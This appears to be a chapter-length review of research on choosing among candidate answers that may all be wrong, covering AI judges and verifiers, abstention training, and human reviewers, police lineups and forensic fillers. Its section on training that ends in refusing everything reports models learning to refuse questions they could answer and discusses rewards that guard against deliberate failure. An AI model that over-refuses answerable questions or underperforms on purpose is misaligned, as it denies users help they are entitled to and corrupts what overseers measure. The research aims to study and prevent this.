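Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share mistakes too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that at least six of eight AI judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Taking the majority of nine judgments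 instead of a single judgment raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting reinforces the verdict most judges already favor, whether or not it is correct, so it is worth testing on a sample before paying for it.

### Verifiers that may accept nothing

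A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects each candidate. Iyengar analyzes a system that returns one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. If a share p of candidates are right, and the verifier accepts right ones with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, then the chance of returning a right answer can't exceed

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

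however many candidates the system generates. With 20% of candidates right, t at 90% and f at 10%, this limit is 69%. On a task where every candidate is wrong, the limit is zero, and the best outcome is that the verifier accepts nothing. With 16 attempts and the same f, that happens only 19% of the time.

Rejecting candidates can also hurt results when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied AI-written patches for real software problems, with an AI verifier rating each patch from 0 to 1. With one attempt per problem, requiring a rating of at least 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, so the cut-off rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The best policy used no cut-off for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. However, Iyengar's scoring treats returning nothing and returning a wrong patch as equal failures. A team that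 spends days cleaning up after wrong patches might want the cut-off even with a single attempt.

A candidate that passes after many failures also deserves extra suspicion. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If one attempt in four passes, about 3% of the passing answers are wrong. If only one in 64 passes, about 64% of the passing answers are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship, and human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. A system that tells the user only that a patch passed leaves out how many other attempts failed.

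### Training on lists whose answer is "none"

Models that choose among candidates may never see an all-wrong list in training. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a model to choose from lists of 2 to 16 solutions, and kept only lists with at least one correct solution. This filter is sensible for teaching a model to pick the best solution, but it gives the model no practice at rejecting every candidate.

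Tam and colleagues tested the obvious remedy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They took training questions from MMLU and added versions with "none of the above" in place of the right answer or a wrong one. The model wrote eight responses to each version, and the researchers kept only the sets that included both right and wrong responses. In one experiment they trained the model to imitate right responses. In the other they used direct preference optimization on pairs of right and wrong responses. These are the accuracy figures on MMLU:

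| | Before | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None of the above" is offered but wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary question | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |

The model could still answer correctly after training, because its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Accuracy fell by about 9 points only when the list offered a rejection option but also contained a correct candidate, presumably because the model rejected too often. Preference training raised accuracy by 29 points on lists with no correct candidate, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 24% of lists have none. For imitation training, the break-even point is about 30%.

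The choice of examples matters as much as their number. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to call software tools and to decline when no tool fit the request. Training on the stock refusals found in widely used public data cut one model's accuracy on ordinary function calls from 88.0% to 31.4%, and filtering them out brought it back to 84.8%. Near-miss examples, in which a tool looks relevant but can't do the job, worked much better. They raised the rate of correctly declining from 75.0% to 89.6%, although the model then became less reliable at asking for confirmation before irreversible actions.

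### Judging each candidate alone

A cut-off works only if the score falls when every candidate is bad, and confidence in the top option often doesn't fall. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos and found that removing the right answer hardly reduced their confidence in whatever they chose instead. Probabilities that must add up to 1 inherently have this problem, as Munot found with decision models.

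Scoring each candidate without showing the model the others avoids the problem, and it doesn't always make the model worse at picking. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026) reports that on one candidate-selection test, the best method that scored options separately was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the best method given the whole list, partly because the second method was sensitive to the order of the options. For choosing software tools, methods given the whole list did slightly better, with 93.4% against 91.1% on one test.

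Scoring each candidate separately can be too coarse to rank good candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so with four candidates the top score was almost always a tie. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare tied answers directly. It picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, even though it could have called a tie, and was right 78.5% of the time.

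A sensible system would score each candidate alone, drop those below the cut-off, and compare only the rest. If none remain, it would skip the comparison and pick no winner. But it would also drop a correct candidate with a low individual score, even one that might have won the comparison.

### What a wrong choice should cost

A model can also learn from rewards when to reject every candidate. Suppose a right choice scores +1, a rejection 0 and a wrong choice −c. If the model has a probability q of choosing correctly, its expected score for choosing is q − c(1 − q), so choosing scores higher on average than rejecting only when q is above c / (1 + c).

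| Penalty for a wrong choice (c) | Choosing pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess can't score worse than a rejection. With a penalty of 1/3, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average if one of them is right.

When every option on the list may be wrong, the model's confidence q has to account for that. Suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the right option is on the list and, if it is, a 60% chance that it is A. Its confidence in A should be 42% (0.7 × 0.6), so with a penalty of 1 it should reject the whole list. A model that only compared the options with each other would use 60% and choose A.

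Several recent training methods start from a penalty of 1, including TruthRL, which *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses as a comparison. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this penalty fixes the break-even point at 50% for every question. Its alternative reward for abstaining falls from 1 on questions the model always gets wrong to −1 on questions it always gets right. But the expected reward for answering still equals the reward for abstaining at 50%, so the change affects how strongly the model learns from very easy and very hard questions, not where it should stop answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar rule with the same break-even point and adds a penalty when the model refuses too much.

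*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. With this reward alone, the model's safest strategy would be to decline every question. A separate penalty for departing from the original model's behavior discourages this, and in the experiments the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

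Small changes in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. A 2-billion-parameter Granite model never abstained when the reward was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3. At 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions, but its correct answers also fell, from up to 67% to about 49%.

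These experiments taught models to say "I don't know", but Kim and Jung found that telling models to abstain if unsure helped little on lists where every option was wrong. Training models to abstain if unsure might have the same weakness unless the training data includes such lists.

### Training that ends in refusing everything

A model that follows the scoring rule perfectly will answer when it is confident enough. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model in training can instead learn to abstain on questions it would usually get right. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 easy questions held back for testing, the typical probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced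 the model to answer these questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

This happens because the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so penalties on hard questions also lower it for easy ones. Once the model almost never answers, it rarely earns points for being right and has little to learn from. Developers usually rely on the penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this drift, but Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect fades at the same rate. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

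A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap", in which the model learns early in training mostly from wrong answers and refusals, so refusing always looks better than answering.

Some training algorithms also change the penalty for wrong answers without anyone intending it. They rescale rewards within a group of responses to the same question. If only one response in the group attempts an answer, its rescaled reward depends on whether it was right, but not on the size of the penalty. A developer who chose a penalty of 4.5 to require 82% confidence would then in effect be requiring only 50%.

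Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence. The confidence report receives a score of 1 − (outcome − confidence)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average and reporting 100% scores 0.70, so the model does better by reporting its confidence accurately. A separate reward for right answers stops the model from failing on purpose to get a high score for predicting the failure. The developer applies the cut-off, the confidence below which the system declines to answer, only when the system is in use, and can change it without retraining. In the small model, this approach raised the share of easy questions answered from 47% to about 80%.

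The successes reported for TruthRL don't contradict this. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, at which the rescaling does no harm, and that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering gave a positive reward on average.

### Do the gains carry over?

Tam and colleagues also tested their trained models on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. Preference training again raised accuracy when "none of the above" was right, from 18.2% to 38.9%, while imitation raised it only to 24.2%. The published averages imply that preference training again lowered accuracy when that option was offered but wrong, from about 39% to 30%.

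Kovalenko and Redchych found narrower transfer. Models trained on examples where the necessary tool was missing didn't learn to decline off-topic requests, although the right response in both cases is to call no tool. The models learned to decline when they saw a particular cue. That suggests training on several kinds of lists with no correct option, including some with tempting options and some with irrelevant ones.

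Cut-offs need resetting whenever the model that writes the candidates changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large Llama model and a small one. At a fixed cut-off, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's under 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar adjusted the cut-offs so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, this was true for only nine. Tests that only pass or fail a program can't be adjusted this way. On one set of programming problems, the basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak early model and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

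A cut-off chosen for one kind of question may not suit another. When Munot asked decision models a yes-or-no question about each option, the best cut-off ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, depending on the model and the data. A single standard cut-off would have worked badly for most of the lists, though these had several right options rather than none.

### What to show after a rejection

A model that rejects too readily is useless, but the system could make a rejection more helpful by returning the best candidate, labeled as failing, and explaining which check it failed and by how much. Even a failing candidate can contain part of the answer, as some wrong patches did in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. A general warning is probably too weak, though, since one didn't stop most students in the study by Eladawy and colleagues from submitting a wrong patch after a wrong suggestion.

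The label also has to be true, and "probably all wrong" may not be. A list can fail the cut-off because it has no right option or because the right option scored badly. In the six-option model, the chance that a rejected list is really all wrong depends on both coverage and the cut-off:

| Top score is below | All-wrong lists flagged | Flagged lists that are all wrong, 50% coverage | Flagged lists that are all wrong, 80% coverage |
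|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24% | 87% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 75% | 43% |
| 2.27 | 93% | 62% | 29% |

A stricter cut-off catches more of the all-wrong lists, but the label becomes less reliable because more good lists also fail. One solution is to use two cut-offs. With 80% coverage, a system could label lists below 0.8 "probably all wrong" and lists between 0.8 and 2.27 "not confirmed". The second label means the options need checking, not that the person should give up on the list.

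If the system tries again after rejecting every candidate, it should probably do so without seeing them. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compared giving a model the earlier candidates with giving it only the original problem. Seeing the candidates raised accuracy by 29.0 percentage points when at least two were right, but lowered it by 12.3 points when all were wrong.

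## Testing and training reviewers with planted wrong options

Employers rarely learn whether a reviewer can recognize a shortlist with no correct option. They can test this by planting options they know are wrong. One way is to add one such option, called a filler, to each real list. If a face search returns five candidates, police could add a similar-looking person who died before the crime, as Stewart and Kukucka suggest. The other way is to mix unmarked lists that contain only wrong options into the reviewer's normal work.

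Planted all-wrong lists measure false selections directly. A filler catches only some of the mistakes on real lists, but it helps to estimate the rest. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 lists of five candidates and a filler, and pick the filler 30 times. If each wrong candidate is as plausible as the filler, reviewers should also have made about 120 other false selections if every list contained the right person (four wrong candidates per list), or about 150 if none did (five per list). Stewart and Kukucka repeat a comparison of lists without fillers to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer".

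Neither method measures misses, so the employer also needs to plant some lists that contain a known right option.

### The same picks with and without fillers

*Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) shows that it matters a lot whether the wrong options are fillers. In the experiment, 541 students compared images from crime videos with mug shots, shown one at a time or six together. They could always answer that nobody matched.

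| | One mug shot | Six mug shots |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit shown: right choice | 83% | 65% |
| Culprit shown: wrong face | – | 22% |
| Culprit shown: miss | 17% | 13% |
| Culprit absent: correct rejection | 80% | 41% |
| Culprit absent: false selection | 20% | 59% |

If only one of the six people is a suspect and all six are equally plausible, the innocent suspect's share of the 59% false-selection rate is about 10%, half the risk of being picked when shown alone. On that assumption, 85% of identified suspects were guilty, compared with 82% for single mug shots. If all six are suspects, as on a face-recognition list, every false selection falls on a suspect, and the share of identified suspects who were guilty drops to 54%. Even among highly confident picks, it drops from 92% to 71%.

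The 85% figure is too high because the students' picks clustered on a few faces. A set without the culprit typically had only about three plausible options. An innocent suspect who was one of those three had a 23% chance of being picked, slightly higher than the 20% for a suspect shown alone. Fillers that look nothing like the culprit don't protect an innocent suspect, and they expose few mistakes. For a face-recognition list, good fillers would probably have to come from the same search as the candidates.

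Yuen also showed students the six faces again after they had chosen one or rejected them all, and asked how sure they were that each unpicked person was not the culprit. Students who had confidently rejected all six at once were right only 78% of the time, hardly better than those who were unsure. Confident judgments that a particular person was not the culprit were right 86% of the time. Reviewers of other shortlists could rate how sure they are that each option is wrong, although this would take longer.

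### Fillers for forensic examiners

Forensic examiners usually compare a sample from a crime scene with one from a single suspect, so they know whose sample the police hope will match. In 2013, Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed the filler-control method, in which the examiner receives the suspect's sample mixed with fillers, which are samples from people known to be innocent, and isn't told which is which. Even an examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed can't tell which sample is the suspect's. Because any match to a filler is an error, these matches should also let laboratories estimate error rates and help examiners learn when they are overconfident.

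Quigley-McBride and Wells presented an early test in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (2017) and published a fingerprint study in 2018. According to Yuen's summary of the 2018 study, fillers reduced false matches to innocent suspects and slightly reduced correct matches to guilty ones. People made some of their false matches to fillers instead, and didn't reject the prints more often. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that the fillers neutralized the effect of suggestive case information on novices, and found the same in a replication.

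A 2025 study, *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, reports detailed error rates for 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students tested on fingerprints with and without fillers.

| | Undergraduates: no fillers | Undergraduates: fillers | Forensic students: no fillers | Forensic students: fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect guilty: matched suspect | 68% | 38% | 67% | 45% |
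| Suspect guilty: matched a filler | – | 41% | – | 35% |
| Suspect guilty: no match | 32% | 21% | 33% | 20% |
| Suspect innocent: matched suspect | 36% | 13% | 30% | 10% |
| Suspect innocent: matched a filler | – | 60% | – | 53% |
| Suspect innocent: no match | 64% | 27% | 70% | 37% |

These results support the main objection to fillers, that they divert errors without helping people tell correct options from wrong ones. Undergraduates who saw fillers were much less likely to correctly reject all the prints than those who didn't. If half of all suspects were guilty, 74% of the undergraduates' matches to a suspect would be right with fillers, compared with 65% without them. But only 56% of their "no match" answers would be right with fillers, compared with 67% without them.

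Smith and colleagues, whose work on lineups Yuen describes, reply that fillers only need to draw more picks away from innocent suspects than from guilty ones, even if they don't improve discrimination. The fillers did that here, reducing the undergraduates' matches to innocent suspects by 63% and to guilty ones by 43%. That is a good reason to use fillers when false accusations are the main worry, but a weaker reason to add them to a list of diagnoses, because a physician who picks a filler has still failed to find the patient's illness.

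In both groups, people who saw fillers were overconfident, with confidence in their matches about 28 percentage points above their accuracy. Without fillers, the undergraduates' confidence was almost exactly right, and the forensic students were slightly underconfident. People matched a filler in about half of the trials and learned of the error each time, but their confidence didn't become more accurate with practice. The researchers suggest that fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks.

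Professionals respond differently. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* tested 43 experienced examiners, who made few errors. With fillers, they made fewer correct identifications and more often called the evidence inconclusive. The fillers occasionally revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Supporters of fillers, including Stewart and Kukucka, also hope to use them to estimate error rates, but that is difficult when errors are so rare. Gibb and Riemen cite a study in which fingerprint examiners declared false matches 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a laboratory would need about 1,000 comparisons of non-matching prints to see one false match.

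Another objection is that examiners have to compare several samples instead of one. *Practical Solutions* tested a version that required less work, with fillers used only when a second person checked a decision, and it still reduced false matches. The 2025 study recommends a different approach, which nobody has yet tested. An intermediary would give the examiner the real pair of prints and a mock pair whose answer is known, without saying which is which. The examiner would judge each pair separately, so the mock pair could expose mistakes without making the real comparison harder.

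### Missing what is rare

How well people do on a planted list may depend on how often they see one. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, describe a tendency to miss whatever is rare, which also affects people who screen baggage. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people compared faces with photo IDs. People missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the IDs showed someone else, and nearly half of them when only 10% did.

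The effect is hard to remove. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) report in *You shall not pass* that people in this line of research kept missing rare mismatches even when experimenters warned them after errors, told them to take more care or let them reconsider. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) found in *When experience does not promote expertise* that experience didn't prevent the effect in security professionals either.

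In the first of the 2020 experiments, 91 students each judged 140 pairs of faces, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. As mismatches became more common, students caught more of them but wrongly rejected more genuine pairs. Their criterion, meaning how readily they called a pair a mismatch, shifted with the frequency of mismatches. Their d′, a measure of how well they told matches from mismatches, did not differ significantly, although a more sensitive analysis found small differences in discrimination. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka varied how often fingerprints matched and found that people missed more matches when matches were rare.

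Some of this adjustment is reasonable. Suppose someone is equally good at recognizing matches and mismatches, and misses 25% of mismatches when half of the pairs are mismatched. In the signal detection model, that implies a d′ of about 1.35. If only 10% of pairs were mismatched, this person would get the most answers right by reporting mismatches so rarely that they missed about 83% of them. The people in Papesh and Goldinger's experiment adjusted much less than that. But a border officer shouldn't aim only for the most right answers, because admitting an impostor usually does more harm than checking a genuine traveler twice.

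### How many lists to plant

The right number of planted lists depends on whether the aim is to test reviewers or to change what they expect. Testing takes only a few planted lists a day. Suppose 5% of real lists are all wrong and a reviewer sees 100 lists a day, two of them planted. If the reviewer picks something from a third of the 50 planted lists seen over five working weeks, the reviewer's true rate of doing so is probably within about 13 percentage points of that. The planted lists raise the share of all-wrong lists to only about 7%, so the test should still measure fairly normal behavior.

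Changing reviewers' expectations takes many more planted lists. For 20% of all lists to have no correct option, the employer would have to plant about 19 for every 100 real ones. Reaching 50% would take 90. The experiments with faces and fingerprints used pairs instead of shortlists, so they don't show what share would work best, but they suggest that an occasional planted list won't make reviewers much more alert.

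If reviewers meet planted lists too often, they may start rejecting good lists. *Determinants of Face Recognition* (2024) notes that in visual search, including trials without the target makes people stricter and increases misses. In the six-option model, suppose real lists have 95% coverage and frequent planting raises a reviewer's criterion from 1.5 to 2.27. Per 1,000 real lists, the reviewer would make about 110 fewer wrong choices but also about 240 fewer right ones. The stricter criterion is worthwhile only if a wrong choice does more than about twice as much harm as losing a right one.

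A recent experiment with AI advice found a similar tradeoff without planting wrong options. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people compare faces with help from software that was right about 93% of the time. The researchers told them that the software was 95% accurate for some pairs and 70% accurate for others. Stating the lower figure raised people's odds of answering correctly by about 44% when the software was wrong, but reduced those odds by 17% when it was right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two stated figures.

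The employer should plant whichever kind of list reviewers rarely see. For passport officers, that is a list that contains a match. White and colleagues acknowledge that matches were far more common in their test than in real work.

Planted lists also need to be realistic. The easiest way to make one is to remove the right option from an ordinary list, but real all-wrong lists often come from harder cases, like the patients the Japanese diagnostic software misdiagnosed. A reviewer who rejects the easy planted lists may still choose a wrong option from a real one. Past cases in which the software omitted the right answer and someone later discovered it would make a fairer test.

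### Feedback and training

Planted lists can be used to give reviewers feedback after each decision, but this can backfire. In their later experiments, Weatherford and colleagues gave some people feedback after every answer, some only after errors, and others none. Feedback made the prevalence effect worse, perhaps because people learned from it how rare mismatches were. The researchers also cite studies in which feedback helped, so the evidence is mixed.

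Feedback can also teach people to trust AI too much. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first completed a round with feedback and advice that was always right. They then relied on the advice more and made more errors when it was wrong. A training round for reviewers should therefore include wrong AI suggestions, although the experiment did not test whether that would prevent overreliance.

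Reviewers can't rely on their own judgment of whether they need training. Mueller and colleagues showed people 160 pairs of faces, 10% of them mismatches, along with the output of software that the researchers described as more than 99.9% accurate. The software was right about every pair. No participant matched its score, and participants had only weak insight into how well they had done.

Training courses have produced little improvement so far. Yuen reports that most attempts to train people in face matching have failed, citing a 2019 study of professional courses by Towler and colleagues. Stewart and Kukucka call the benefits of training small and inconsistent. Mueller and colleagues mention a more hopeful result, in which German passport officers did better than novices. But officers who had served longer did worse, so any benefit may have come from their initial training and faded with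 time.

Professional guidelines recommend comparing faces feature by feature, including details such as nose shape and wrinkles. Yuen notes that little research validates this method for identifying people from video. Scores vary widely among examiners who use it, and some are below the average for untrained people. These scores don't isolate the effect of the method, because examiners also differ in natural ability and experience.

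Teaching people that they are allowed to reject a list may be easier than teaching them to compare faces. Practicing on a lineup without the Queen may have helped older adults by showing them that they could reject it. Before new reviewers start work, an employer could openly give them a few lists in which every option is obviously wrong.

Gibb and Riemen propose an "Error Proof Lab" for experienced fingerprint examiners. The lab would give them very similar prints from different people, chosen to provoke mistakes, and then study how the mistakes happened. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators examine accidents to prevent more of them, not to assign blame. Forensic examiners have lost their certification or their jobs over errors. Reviewers who fear the same for picking a planted option have a strong reason to reject any list they are unsure about, including lists that contain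 a correct option.
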